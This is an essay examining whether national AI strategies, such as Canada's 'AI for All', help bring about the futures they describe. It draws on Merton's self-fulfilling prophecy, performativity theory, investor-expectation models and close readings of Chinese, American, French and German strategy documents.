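# National AI strategies as self-fulfilling texts

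## What a national AI strategy is, and what it would mean for one to fulfil itself

A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for artificial intelligence. It usually describes a future in which AI changes the economy, public services and the country's standing in the world, and sets out funding, rules and targets for getting there. Governments have issued them since 2017.

Some scholars argue that national AI strategies help produce the future they describe, because ministries, investors, firms and rival governments read the description and act on it. Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach made the best-known version of this argument in a study of four early strategies. It is an ambitious causal claim, since it implies that the world would be different if governments had written something else.

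### Beginnings and numbers

Canada had one of the first strategies, and it was modest. The Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* began in 2017 with C$125 million to attract and train researchers and support three research institutes, in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. A second phase, from 2021, turned to getting businesses to use AI.

The number of countries with a national AI strategy depends on what one counts. Radu (2026), in *Charting the AI Landscape*, found that more than 80 countries released an official one between 2017 and mid-2025. Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures*, count 56 because they include only countries with a current flagship strategy in their own database. OECD.AI's policy database, *National AI policies & strategies* (2021), lists over 1,000 "AI policy initiatives", which are much smaller than strategies, from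 69 countries and territories plus the European Union.

In the EU, 24 of 27 member states have a national AI strategy, according to the European Commission's *New OECD-EC Report*. Recent growth has come largely from poorer countries. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a survey of the field by the Stanford University institute HAI, names Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Nepal and Jamaica among the places with new frameworks. It also warns that counts like these record what governments have published, which is evidence of intent and not of progress.

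### What a strategy contains

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy: AI for All* (Government of Canada, 2026) is a typical example of a national AI strategy. A minister for AI signed the foreword, and the prime minister announced the strategy. In the United States, the White House issues the equivalent papers.

The Canadian document opens with a vision in which nations that lead in AI "will increasingly shape global markets" and the transformation is "already underway". Its diagnosis is that Canada invents AI but has "a major adoption gap". Only 12% of businesses used AI in the year to mid-2025, and the country ranks 44th of 47 on AI training and literacy. The funding includes C$50 million for a national AI safety institute and C$200 million for health projects. Most of the rules, including a new privacy law and online safety laws, are still to come. The targets are to raise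 business use of AI from 12% to 60% by 2034 and to create up to 250,000 new jobs through AI adoption by 2031.

Some tasks go to named bodies. For example, the safety institute will evaluate AI models, and the national statistics agency will help track how AI affects jobs. In October 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney added a council of outside experts. The council only advises, and ministers and departments stay accountable for what happens (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Baxter (2026), in *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy*, called the strategy "light on timelines and details".

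Other national strategies cover much of the same ground. Radu compared 25 strategies under eight headings: use of AI in government, ethics, regulation, the environment, international cooperation, public investment, business conditions, and workforce skills. The coverage is uneven, and most governments omit AI's environmental impact. Including a topic also doesn't guarantee funding for it. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who rank 195 governments on their readiness for AI, report that many countries with a strategy still lack dedicated funding.

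Judging whether a strategy fulfilled itself requires separating what the government promised to do from what it expected to happen anyway, which is difficult because strategies mix the two. In the list of outcomes near the front of Canada's strategy, for example, the government states that the strategy will "help create up to 250,000 new jobs". Ten pages later it projects "over 250,000" new AI-relevant jobs by the same year, provided that it and employers take the right actions. The same number is first an upper limit on the jobs the strategy might help create, then a lower limit on the jobs the government forecasts. Elsewhere the government does separate the two, citing forecasts that wider use of AI will raise labour productivity by 0.3% to 1.1% a year "even before the Strategy's impacts".

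### Orders, reports and speeches

The word "strategy" covers documents with very different legal force. In January 2025 the US president signed an executive order that cancelled earlier AI directives and set a new policy that federal agencies must follow. That July the White House published its *AI Action Plan*, a broad strategy paper, along with three more orders on data centres, exports and government purchasing. A short set of legislative recommendations followed in March 2026, which have no legal force unless Congress acts on them. Antoine and Chalmers, who score strategies by theme, used the Action Plan to represent the United States. They concede that using the March text would have put the country elsewhere on their map.

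Britain's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 is an expert's report. The entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote it as a list of recommendations, and the government published its reply alongside. A strategy can also reach the public as a speech. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, launched *AI for All* at Toronto General Hospital, and the transcript, *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada's new national artificial intelligence strategy*, opens with the hospital's staff and their innovations.

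These differences matter for the claim that strategies fulfil themselves. When an agency carries out an order, the order has had an effect, but the idea of prophecy isn't needed to explain it. A speech binds no one, so if firms invest differently after hearing one, they do so because their expectations have changed.

### Merton's bank

The idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy comes from the American sociologist Robert K. Merton. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), he described it as "a false definition of the situation" that prompts "a new behavior which makes the originally false conception come true".

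Merton's example is an invented bank, the Last National, in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is not, and some depositors queue to withdraw their money. The queue alarms other depositors, who join it. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the Last National fails, and the people who spread the rumour can point to the failure as proof that they were right. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. In another of his examples, which is closer to AI policy, two nations come to believe that war between them is "inevitable" and arm against each other, which helps to cause the war.

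Merton required the original belief to be false. This is hard to apply to AI strategies, since nobody can say whether "AI will transform the economy" was false in 2017. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, instead requires the belief to be arbitrary, meaning that a different belief would have led to a different outcome. Biggs also requires at least some of the people involved to think, mistakenly, that the belief merely reflected the facts. British drivers keep to the left because they expect others to, but they all know this, so the practice is a convention rather than a self-fulfilling prophecy.

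For national AI strategies, a workable definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy is a description that is false or unsettled when it is made and becomes true because people act on it. By that standard, a government that sets a 60% target, pays for training and reaches 60% has carried out a plan rather than fulfilled a prophecy. A sentence that presents the spread of AI as a fact the country has to face could be a self-fulfilling prophecy.

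Merton's own example is weaker than it looks. In the statistical work Biggs reviews on American bank failures in the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932, the banks that failed already differed from the survivors before the panic. Runs could force a sound bank to suspend withdrawals for a time, but there is little evidence that they often destroyed solvent ones. Many of the depositors in those queues may therefore have been right about their bank. If so, their belief reflected the bank's condition instead of causing it, though someone watching the queue could not have told the difference.

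### When the described future arrives, and when it does not

The same ambiguity hangs over any strategy that seems to have come true. Suppose that in 2034 60% of Canadian businesses do use AI.

The strategy may have helped to cause this through training and cheap access to computing. It may also have done so by raising expectations. A manager who hears from the government that AI is about to reshape every industry may buy it for fear of being left behind.

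Or the officials may have forecast correctly. *Canadian business use of AI doubled over last year* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that 6.1% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to the second quarter of 2024, and 12.2% a year later. By the second quarter of 2026 the share was 19.2%, according to Statistics Canada's *Business Conditions* (2026). The agency ran that last survey from early April to early May (Statistics Canada, *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada*, 2026), and the government launched *AI for All* on 4 June. Business use had therefore tripled in two years before the public could read the strategy. It rose by seven percentage points in the latest year. At that rate it would pass 60% in 2032, two years ahead of the target, even if the new strategy had no effect.

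A straight-line projection is crude, and adoption could stall among firms with little use for AI. The earlier period is also not a clean baseline, because Canada already had a strategy then. The second phase of that strategy aimed at exactly this kind of business use, so it may have caused some of the trend.

A strategy and the outcome it describes may also have a common cause. Cheap and capable AI models give firms a reason to adopt AI and governments a reason to write strategies. An industry that wants public money for data centres may press for both the money and the wording that justifies it. In such cases the strategy need not reflect any foresight, because the same force influenced both the text and the outcome. As with a correct forecast, the 60% would still be reached without the document. But if lobbying lies behind both, an investigator asking who shaped the future would need to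 look at the lobbying rather than the strategy.

These explanations can all be partly true. A strategy might speed up a change that was coming anyway, or determine which firms profit from it.

A strategy can also fail to bring about the future it describes. The money may never come, or a new government may lose interest. Canada proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in early 2025, as Iida and colleagues note; the rules promised in 2026 could go the same way. A prediction can also fail because people take it seriously. In a footnote, Merton mentioned the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that stops it from coming true. An adoption drive that made the public distrust AI would be an example. Failures matter to the argument because a scholar who looks only at strategies whose futures arrived will overestimate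 how common self-fulfilment is.

### The missing comparison

These cases differ in their counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the strategy. If business use reaches 60% with the strategy and would have reached 55% without it, the strategy raised use by five percentage points. If use would have reached 60% anyway, the strategy had no effect on it, even if its prediction was exact. Researchers can observe only one of the two figures and have to estimate the other.

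Biggs asks two questions: whether a belief can make itself true, and whether this happens often enough to matter. Experiments in schools show why both are needed. Researchers told teachers that certain pupils, actually picked at random, had unusual promise. Under the most favourable conditions, those pupils then scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on IQ tests, a modest effect. But teachers' ordinary expectations are usually accurate, so most classrooms have few false beliefs that could come true. The experiments therefore show that a belief can make itself true, but provide almost no evidence on whether this happens often enough to matter.

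No single kind of evidence on AI strategies covers every step from text to belief to action to outcome. Close reading establishes what future a document describes and whether it leaves room for any other. Coding many strategies with the same scheme shows how much governments differ, and any comparison between them depends on those differences. Survey experiments, which show a narrative to some people and not to others, can isolate the step from text to belief, but only for the people sampled and usually only for a short time.

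Statistical studies come closest to estimating what would have happened without a policy, because they compare the countries or firms it affected with those it did not. The comparison is valid only if both groups would otherwise have followed similar trends, but governments that write strategies early tend to have strong AI industries already. Histories that trace the sequence of decisions can show whether officials and investors acted in response to a strategy. Lobbying records can help show whether a strategy and its funding had a common cause, by revealing who wanted both before either existed. Audits can establish whether the promised outcomes occurred at all.

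## Theories of how a policy text can bring about what it describes

A national AI strategy might help to bring about the future it describes in at least five ways. Some statements become true when an official with the right authority issues them. Others lead investors to expect that other investors will join in. A hope can become a target that officials have to meet, and the state can fund a particular vision of the good society. Early spending can also make it harder to change course later.

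Scholars of AI policy tend to use these mechanisms together. *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) treats strategies as a "hybrid of policy and discourse" and uses research on expectations, myths and political visions to explain their effects. Combining the mechanisms suits documents that contain both visions and budgets, but it makes the argument hard to test because different facts would count against each mechanism.

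### Declaration

The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that some sentences do something instead of describing something. When the right person says "I name this ship the *Queen Elizabeth*" at a launch, the ship gets that name. Austin called such sentences performative, hence the word "performativity". They work only if there is an accepted procedure and the speaker has the authority to carry it out. A passer-by who grabs the bottle and shouts a name has not named the ship.

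Austin also distinguished what people do *in* saying something from what they cause *by* saying it. A minister who announces an AI safety institute makes a promise. If the announcement leads an engineer to turn down a job abroad, the minister has helped cause that decision. Convention makes the announcement a promise but does not guarantee that the engineer will respond to it. Most of the effects that scholars attribute to AI strategies resemble the engineer's decision, so claims about them need the same kind of evidence as other causal claims.

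Some government texts bring about what they describe by declaring it. A statute defines a term, and an appropriation act makes money legally available. Strategies seldom have that power. Ministers can include C$50 million for a safety institute in a strategy, but Parliament has to approve the money.

The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, is an unusually clear example of a declaration. It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the requirement covers official letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording.

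The order borrows its definition of Super Intelligence from the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that can, for goals people set, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The AI industry usually uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect beyond the best human minds. The order therefore immediately made it true that the US government uses Super Intelligence, as the order defines it, without making any computer more intelligent. The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, but only Congress can enact one.

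Even official vocabulary took time to change. *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026), a commentator's log of government web pages by date, records that on 2 October the site AI.gov used "AI" 45 times and never used the new term. By 29 October the site was called SI.gov and no longer used "AI" at all. In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that both terms were still in use. Half of the 12 research projects listed in one Energy Department announcement included "AI".

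The order has no force outside the federal executive. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", but Elon Musk and the computer maker Michael Dell adopted the new term within days without being required to. In Austin's terms, Trump changed the agencies' official vocabulary in signing the order, and influenced Musk and Dell, if at all, by signing it. An earlier renaming had the same limit. *The Department of War?* (2025) explains that Trump's order of that year put "Department of War" on signs and press releases, while contracts and court filings still have to name the Department of Defense.

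The declaration would have failed if agencies had gone on writing "AI" and nobody had minded. The performance of AI systems has no bearing on whether it succeeded. The new name might still have wider effects. Wiley expects trouble if federal terms diverge from those in state laws and international standards, and a grander name might attract more money. The name "artificial intelligence" itself dates from a 1955 research proposal by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and others, who used it partly to raise funds, as Rehak (2025) recounts in *AI Narrative Breakdown*. But a name that attracts money does so by changing what funders expect.

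### Expectations that investors share

The sociology of expectations studies how talk about a technology's future affects what people do now. Mads Borup and colleagues wrote in a 2006 article, the field's standard statement, that expectations "guide activities, provide structure and legitimation, attract interest and foster investment" (quoted in Bareis and Katzenbach). A field that seems promising attracts money and talent, which help it deliver what was promised.

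The sociologist Jens Beckert explains in *Imagined Futures* (2016) why stories about the future can influence even people who are trying to be rational. Investors in a new technology have no record from which to calculate the odds, so they have to act as if some account of the future were true, and they look for one that others are acting on too.

A small example shows what this mechanism requires. An investor is considering backing a cluster of AI firms, which will pay off only if enough other people invest, because the firms need to share data centres, staff and customers. She gains 3 if enough others invest and loses 2 if too few do. If she thinks the probability that enough others will invest is p, her expected return is 3p − 2(1 − p), or 5p − 2. She invests when this is above zero, which means when p exceeds 0.4.

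Suppose that every investor starts with p at 0.3. The expected return is −0.5, so nobody invests, the cluster fails, and the investors' doubts look well founded. Now suppose that the government publishes a strategy that presents the cluster's success as more or less settled, and p rises to 0.5. The expected return becomes +0.5, so everybody invests and the cluster succeeds. The technology and its costs are the same in both cases, so the strategy brought about the success it described.

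The strategy needs to be public because p concerns other investors. A confidential briefing on the benefits of AI might not change p, but a speech is more likely to raise it if everyone hears it and knows that everyone else did too. Partial success can be worse than none. If the cluster needs 60 investors out of 100 and the strategy persuades only 50, the cluster fails and each of the 50 loses 2. They will probably be harder to persuade next time.

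### The same investment without the persuasion

Suppose p is 0.3 again, but the government pays each investor a subsidy of 1, whatever happens, instead of publishing a strategy. An investor now gains 4 or loses 1, so her expected return is 4p − (1 − p), or 5p − 1. The threshold falls to 0.2, so a p of 0.3 is enough for her to invest. Everybody invests and the cluster succeeds because of the subsidy, without a text changing anyone's expectations.

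Her expected return in this case is +0.5, the same as after the persuasive strategy. An economist who had the investment figures could not tell the two cases apart without also knowing what investors expected of one another before and after publication.

Real strategies usually combine persuasion with money, and it may then be impossible to divide the resulting investment into a share due to each. A subsidy of 0.25 lowers the threshold from 0.4 to 0.35. If the text also raises p from 0.3 to 0.38, the investor goes ahead. She would not have invested with the text alone, because 0.38 is below 0.4, or with the subsidy alone, because 0.3 is below 0.35. Since the investment required both, no particular share of it can be attributed to the text.

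A guarantee is harder still to classify. Suppose the government promises to cover the investor's loss if too few others join. She can no longer lose, so she invests at any p above zero. Everyone else does the same, the cluster succeeds, and the government never pays. Deposit insurance protects banks like Merton's Last National in the same way. The promise worked only because the government could have paid, so the lack of spending in the public accounts is weak evidence that words alone caused the investment.

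Finally, suppose AI has become so useful that the investor gains 3 if others join and 1 even if they don't. She will invest whether or not she expects them to join, so a strategy that predicts her investment forecasts it correctly without causing it. Canadian businesses' growing use of AI before the 2026 strategy may be an example.

The expectations mechanism would be less plausible in a particular case if investors' beliefs about one another did not change when the strategy appeared, or changed without affecting where they put their money. It would also be less plausible if investors who had never heard of the strategy invested just as much as those who had. An increase in investment after publication is weak evidence for the mechanism, because the subsidy could explain it as well as the forecast could.

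### From promise to requirement

In the 1990s, Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described a process in which expectations start to bind people, whereas nobody in the investor example is obliged to do anything. Researchers promise that a technology will deliver something. If funders accept the promise, they put it on an agenda, and milestones follow. Anyone who then misses a milestone has to explain why. Bareis and Katzenbach apply this to AI strategies, in which a bold promise can turn into "a notion of requirement and necessity".

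Moore's law is a familiar example of a self-fulfilling prediction outside AI policy. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate and predicted that this would continue. Chipmakers came to plan around the prediction and wrote shared roadmaps based on it. An engineer who doubted the next doubling still had to work towards it, because competitors would be doing so. Governments that read each other's AI plans can put one another under similar pressure.

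Unlike investors' shared expectations, a requirement can lead people to act even if they don't believe the promise behind it. If Canadian business use of AI stands at 35% in 2030, against a target of 60% by 2034, the responsible minister will have to answer for the gap, even if the minister always thought the target was unrealistic. The minister might then pay for more training.

A minister who has to meet an AI adoption target might also count more systems as AI. Rehak uses the term "Zeitgeist AI" for the habit of calling almost any digital system AI, and cites a 2022 German report on public administration which found that projects described as AI-based often use conventional software. Adoption targets invite this form of self-fulfilment, in which a target can be met without any increase in the use of AI.

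The mechanism is absent where governments miss their targets without consequences such as extra funding, an inquiry or awkward questions in parliament. This may be common. Iida and colleagues found that many countries with a strategy have no dedicated funding for it, which suggests that many promises never become requirements.

### Visions with a state behind them

In a 2009 comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea, Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a shared, institutionally backed vision of a desirable society to be reached through technology. In the American vision, the state's main job was to contain a dangerous technology, while in the Korean one, nuclear power was a means of national development. Although the two countries had much the same reactors available, Americans almost stopped ordering new plants after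 the 1970s, while Korea kept building them.

An imaginary goes beyond an expectation by including a view of what is good and who should be in charge. Jasanoff and Kim tied the idea to "active exercises of state power", such as choosing priorities and allocating funds. It appeals to scholars of AI strategies because a government can fund the AI-driven transformation it imagines. Bareis and Katzenbach add that later research found imaginaries to be more varied and disputed than a single official vision would suggest.

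*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) extends the concept to companies, using essays by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its most useful idea is what Barkett calls foreclosure, where supporters of an established vision do not have to argue against alternatives because these "simply do not appear". The investor in the earlier example at least considers staying out. But if every official document equates AI with large data centres, she may never consider a cluster built around small models, and so never estimate its probability.

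Foreclosure is difficult to observe because the evidence for it is that something didn't happen. Comparing countries could still provide evidence against the theory. If governments with similar resources and very different visions funded the same things, the visions would have had little effect. If budgets differed along with visions, that would support the theory but not prove it. South Korea, for example, had little coal, oil or gas of its own, while the United States had plenty, which might explain both South Korea's enthusiasm for nuclear power and its reactors.

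### Lock-in

Lock-in is a state in which earlier commitments make a course hard to leave, even for a better one. The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the standard account in the 1980s. When each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next, an early lead can become permanent, even if the lead was accidental and another technology would have been better.

Bareis and Katzenbach conclude that when governments describe an AI future and then commit substantial resources to it, the combination has "a performative lock-in function".

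Suppose a country's present course is worth 10 a year, a better one is worth 12, and switching costs 15. With five years left, switching would gain only 10, so the government stays on its present course. With ten years left, it would gain 20, so the government should switch. The decision depends on the cost of leaving, not on the money already spent. The strength of the lock-in therefore depends on what the government bought. Computer chips age within a few years, while a power station may run for decades, and a workforce trained for one industry takes time to retrain.

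Lock-in can make a short-lived effect last. If a strategy raises investors' confidence for only a year, and they spend that year building things they can't easily sell, the strategy's effect lasts longer than the confidence. But lock-in does not show that the strategy caused the spending, since spending that began with a lobbyist's phone call is just as hard to reverse.

Easy reversal would count against lock-in, and governments can easily reverse the documents themselves, as the US president did in January 2025. Bareis and Katzenbach note that AI strategies face "radical dismissals" when governments change. Any lock-in must come from what people built or learned while the strategy was in force, and a researcher who wants to show it has to estimate how hard it would have been to change course.

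### Four grades of performativity

These mechanisms can be weak or strong, and sometimes they make what a text describes less likely. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied financial economics, wrote in *Is Economics Performative?* (2006) that to call economics performative is to argue that it "does things, rather than simply describing" an external reality. MacKenzie's book of the same year, *An Engine, Not a Camera*, distinguishes four grades of performativity.

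In generic performativity, people merely use a theory. In effective performativity, its use affects what happens. Barnesian performativity, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, occurs when using the theory makes the world more like the theory, and counterperformativity occurs when using it makes the world less like it.

Canada's strategy, *AI for All*, would reach the generic grade of performativity if a civil servant merely quoted it in a call for grant applications. If the quotation changed which firms won the grants, the performativity would be effective. If business use of AI rose towards 60% as a result, it would be Barnesian, the minimum grade for a self-fulfilling prophecy. If a rush of badly planned projects instead put firms off AI and use fell, it would be counterperformative.

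MacKenzie's main case is the pricing of options, which are rights to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. An options exchange opened in Chicago in 1973, the year Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost. Traders bought options that looked cheap by the formula and sold those that looked expensive, which pushed market prices towards the formula's prices. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory*, concluded that the theory succeeded partly because traders used it this way and partly because "markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate", not simply because it described patterns that already existed.

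In the period that Brisset re-examines, the success lasted from 1973 to 1987. By then large investors were selling as prices fell, a technique called portfolio insurance that was derived from the same theory. Their selling probably worsened the crash of October 1987, a fall so large that it was practically impossible under the theory. Option prices have fitted the original formula less well ever since. If MacKenzie's reading is right, the same theory was Barnesian for years and then became counterperformative.

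This is probably the best-documented case of a theory that helped to make itself true. A trader who spotted a gap between the formula and the market could make money by closing it, many times a day. AI strategies lack this advantage, because nobody profits simply by moving a country's AI adoption rate closer to the figure in a strategy. Subsidies or fear of missing out might motivate people instead, but both are slower and harder to trace.

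### Whether scholars claim performativity too easily

People make markets and policies by acting on ideas, so any text that officials use is performative in the weak sense that it influences what they do. The claim that national AI strategies are performative is true but adds little if it means only this.

A claim that an AI strategy is self-fulfilling is best judged by what MacKenzie calls Barnesian performativity, in which using a text makes the world more like its description. MacKenzie rejects the view that any formula would have come true with enough authority behind it, and MacKenzie and Millo say that performativity "has limits". A formula that priced options badly would have cost its users money. For an AI strategy, the equivalent test is whether a different text with the same budget would have led to a different outcome. Quotations from the strategy in later documents show only that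 people used it, which is the weaker, generic kind of performativity.

A related doubt is that these texts merely signal what powerful actors already want. Presenting a future as inevitable is good for a company's share price, and a strategy may do no more than reveal which industries the government plans to fund. Barkett concedes that this reading "is not wrong", at least for company essays, but calls it incomplete. On Barkett's account, a chief executive who writes about humanity's future also helps to create the role of humanity's guide, and with it the interests that the essay appears to express. This may be true, but showing it would require evidence of what the executive wanted, and how much others deferred to the executive, before and after the essay. Barkett studied two essays by close reading, and says that this method does not establish how readers receive them.

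### Limits that confidence cannot move

In management research, Fabrizio Ferraro, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton argued in 2005 that economic theories can make people behave as the theories assume. Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss (2009) replied in *Social Reality, the Boundaries of Self-Fulfilling Prophecy, and Economics* that false theories can be self-fulfilling only within limits set by objective reality and human nature. AI policy has such limits too. A strategy cannot generate electricity, and predicting that AI will replace most doctors does not enable AI to diagnose patients.

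The investor example can account for this. Let q be the probability that the technology works if enough people invest, and assume that q doesn't depend on p. The investor now gains only if others join and the technology works, so p times q has to exceed 0.4. If q is 0.8, p has to exceed 0.5, so the strategy that raised p to exactly 0.5 just fails. If q is 0.4 or less, even certainty that the others will invest isn't enough. Moore's law met a limit of this kind as components approached the size of a few atoms. The pace slowed, although the whole industry had expected and planned for more.

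Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton (2009), in *How and Why Theories Matter*, answered that they had never claimed theories always fulfil themselves. For a theory to do so, they argued, people must know of it, be able to act on it and change their arrangements to fit it, and its supporters must have the power to make those changes. Felin and Foss (2009), in *Performativity of Theory, Arbitrary Conventions, and Possible Worlds*, were not satisfied and called the underlying view of theory and social reality scientifically problematic.

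Both sides have a point, and for AI strategies their positions are more compatible than the tone of the exchange suggests. Governments plainly have the power to change things, but it is much less certain that the managers who are supposed to adopt AI have read the strategy or know what is in it. Some material limits can be overcome with money, since a government that expects an electricity shortage can build power stations. A narrower claim is still defensible, that where several futures are feasible, a text may help determine which one comes about. Anyone who makes that claim has to show that more than one future was feasible.

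### Co-production

Bareis and Katzenbach write that governments help in "coproducing" the futures they describe. Co-production is Jasanoff's term for the idea that people's knowledge of the world and their ways of organising society shape each other. The term is a sensible description of how AI policy develops, since officials respond to the technology and also partly shape how it develops.

Almost any outcome fits the idea that a vision and society produce each other. If AI spreads as a strategy described, that counts as an example, and if it doesn't, the explanation is that the vision was contested or another one prevailed. Bareis and Katzenbach also draw on Vincent Mosco's view that myths are "neither true nor false, but living or dead". That view is a good reason to ask why a vision is attractive, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether the vision changed what people built.

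Jasanoff would reply that co-production is a way of looking at things, an "idiom" in her word, and that a single failed prediction doesn't refute a framework of this kind. Economists say much the same of supply and demand. The reply is fair, but a framework that accommodates every outcome can only suggest causal claims, not support them. The claim that strategies lock countries into AI futures is causal, and Bareis and Katzenbach reached it by a method that, as they say, focuses more on the structure of arguments than on policies and funding.

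A falsifiable version of the theory might be that fewer businesses would be using AI in 2034 if Canada's government had offered the same money and training without describing the AI transformation as already underway.

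## Close readings of how strategies present AI as inevitable

A researcher needs to know what the existing strategies claim before asking whether different ones would have had a different effect. Bareis and Katzenbach read strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany and concluded that all four governments make much the same argument, which is that AI is coming whatever anyone does, that the country has to adopt it to keep up with its rivals, and that the government therefore has to lead.

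As of 2024, their paper was the most cited article of the previous three years in its journal, *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, according to *National Tech Rhetoric in a Global AI Race* (Bareis 2025), a doctoral dissertation that includes the paper. The paper's evidence consists of quotations and an interpretation of how they fit together, so its strength depends on how the two researchers chose the quotations and whether other readers would interpret them the same way.

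### How to read a strategy for its argument

Bareis and Katzenbach used interpretive discourse analysis. In this method, a researcher first chooses a set of texts and a rule for what belongs in it. She reads every text closely and notes themes as they appear, without starting from a fixed list. She then groups the themes into a few clusters and works out how the clusters form an argument, including any steps the drafters left unstated.

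DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) of the plan that China's State Council issued in July 2017 includes the sentence: "AI has become a new focus of international competition." An interpretive reader might label the theme "rivalry" and group the sentence with an American promise that the United States "remains the global leader in AI". She would also notice that the Chinese drafters go on to write that other countries are trying to seize the initiative, and conclude that China must "take the development of AI to the national strategic level". The drafters use the sentence about competition as a premise to rule out inaction.

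The British linguist Norman Fairclough developed a different approach, critical discourse analysis, which pays more attention to grammar and power. Fairclough's followers examine the wording of a text, then how people produce and use it, and then the social relations it supports. The Chinese sentence names no competitors, because the drafters used the noun "competition" instead of a verb that would have needed a subject. It also presents AI as something that "has become" the focus, without identifying anyone who made it so. A critical reader would ask which ministries and companies gain when the public sees the rivalry as inevitable instead of as a choice governments made.

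The example also shows how easily such an analysis can go too far. The drafters name the competitors in the next sentence, as "the world's major developed countries". Chinese verbs also do not mark tense, so "has become" is partly the translators' decision, and an argument from grammar needs to be based on the original Chinese.

The Australian political theorist Carol Bacchi uses a method called "What's the problem represented to be?", which works back from a government's proposal to the problem it implies. The Chinese drafters tell officials to "encourage enterprises and organizations to provide AI skills training for employees". If training is the remedy, the problem must be that workers lack skills, whereas a proposal to give unions a veto over automation would imply a different problem. The training proposal assumes that AI will change workers' jobs and that the workers should do the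 adapting. Bacchi would then look for what it leaves unquestioned, such as whether an employer should automate a given job at all, or who should get the savings.

Bacchi's method suits the study of inevitability particularly well, because the main effect of calling something inevitable is to exclude alternatives from discussion. Bareis and Katzenbach focused more on how governments construct this claim.

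### The same argument in four countries

Bareis and Katzenbach analysed 14 documents, dated from July 2017 to June 2021. Five are American, and three each come from China, France and Germany. They included only documents that a government in office between 2016 and 2020 had labelled and published as an AI strategy, and that contained some policy measures. They made an exception for the Biden administration, which had just taken office.

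The corpus does not follow the rule strictly. It includes a summary of a White House summit, a speech by President Emmanuel Macron, a French web page and the German government's comments on a European Union white paper. Two of the documents, the US National Defense Strategy and Germany's High-Tech Strategy, cover far more than AI. The Obama administration's AI reports of late 2016 are missing, so the American documents come mostly from Donald Trump's first term.

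The researchers read all the documents without regard to country and grouped what they found into four "building blocks", which they call inevitability, necessity, uncertainty and leadership.

The strategies make AI seem inevitable by describing it as a force that is about to transform society. The Chinese plan opens with the prediction that AI "will profoundly change human society and life and change the world". Some officials present this as a break with all previous history, others as the latest in a line of triumphs. Michael Kratsios, then a White House technology adviser, told the 2018 summit that American oil had fuelled the world's industries and American medicine had conquered diseases, before turning to machine learning. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that both versions inspire what historians call the technological sublime, the awe that people once felt before mountains and later before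 railways. On this account, people in awe of a technology tend to forget that somebody decides what gets built.

The strategies argue that AI is necessary by pointing to other countries. The US Defense Department warned that a failure to adopt AI would result in "legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people", weaker alliances and a lower standard of living. In making this argument, officials tie technology to the economy and the economy to the survival of society, which makes AI seem indispensable to every country.

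After presenting some things as certain, officials dwell on what is uncertain. Kratsios spoke of "new industries we can't yet imagine", and other speakers listed dangers. This uncertainty is useful to a government because it creates an opening for someone to take charge. Macron told an audience at the Collège de France, "You can count on me to build the true renaissance that Europe needs". The Chinese drafters called for stronger leadership and for officials to carry out the plan "with a spirit of hammering nails".

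The quotations vary in how strongly they present AI as inevitable. The Chinese sentence is a flat prediction. Trump, however, spoke of revolutions that "could" improve almost every aspect of life, and Kratsios told the summit that "we can take hold of the future and make it our own". Macron said within moments that the revolution "is happening today" and that "we have to choose". All three speakers expressed excitement and urgency, but none said that people could not influence the outcome.

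Counting both a break with history and a continuation of it as signs of inevitability is also a problem. Almost any enthusiastic statement about a technology describes it as one or the other, so nearly every strategy would count as presenting AI as inevitable.

The documents are stronger evidence that governments present AI as necessary, something the country cannot risk missing, than that they present it as unstoppable. All four governments explicitly measure themselves against rivals, although the German example, that "the fast beat the slow", comes from the High-Tech Strategy and is about digitalisation in general.

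### An unstoppable technology and a state in charge

Bareis and Katzenbach call the strategies' turn to leadership "somewhat inconsistent" with the earlier presentation of AI as unstoppable, since leaders would have no clear role if AI could not be stopped. They explain the turn as a rhetorical sequence in which a government first makes its audience feel small and then offers to take responsibility.

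Separating whether AI arrives from how it arrives removes part of the inconsistency. In 2018 the French government could not stop American and Chinese companies from developing AI, but it could decide how French hospitals used it. The German strategy similarly describes the task as "shaping the structural changes driven by digitalisation". This wording treats the changes as given and their form as open, which was close to accurate for a single medium-sized country.

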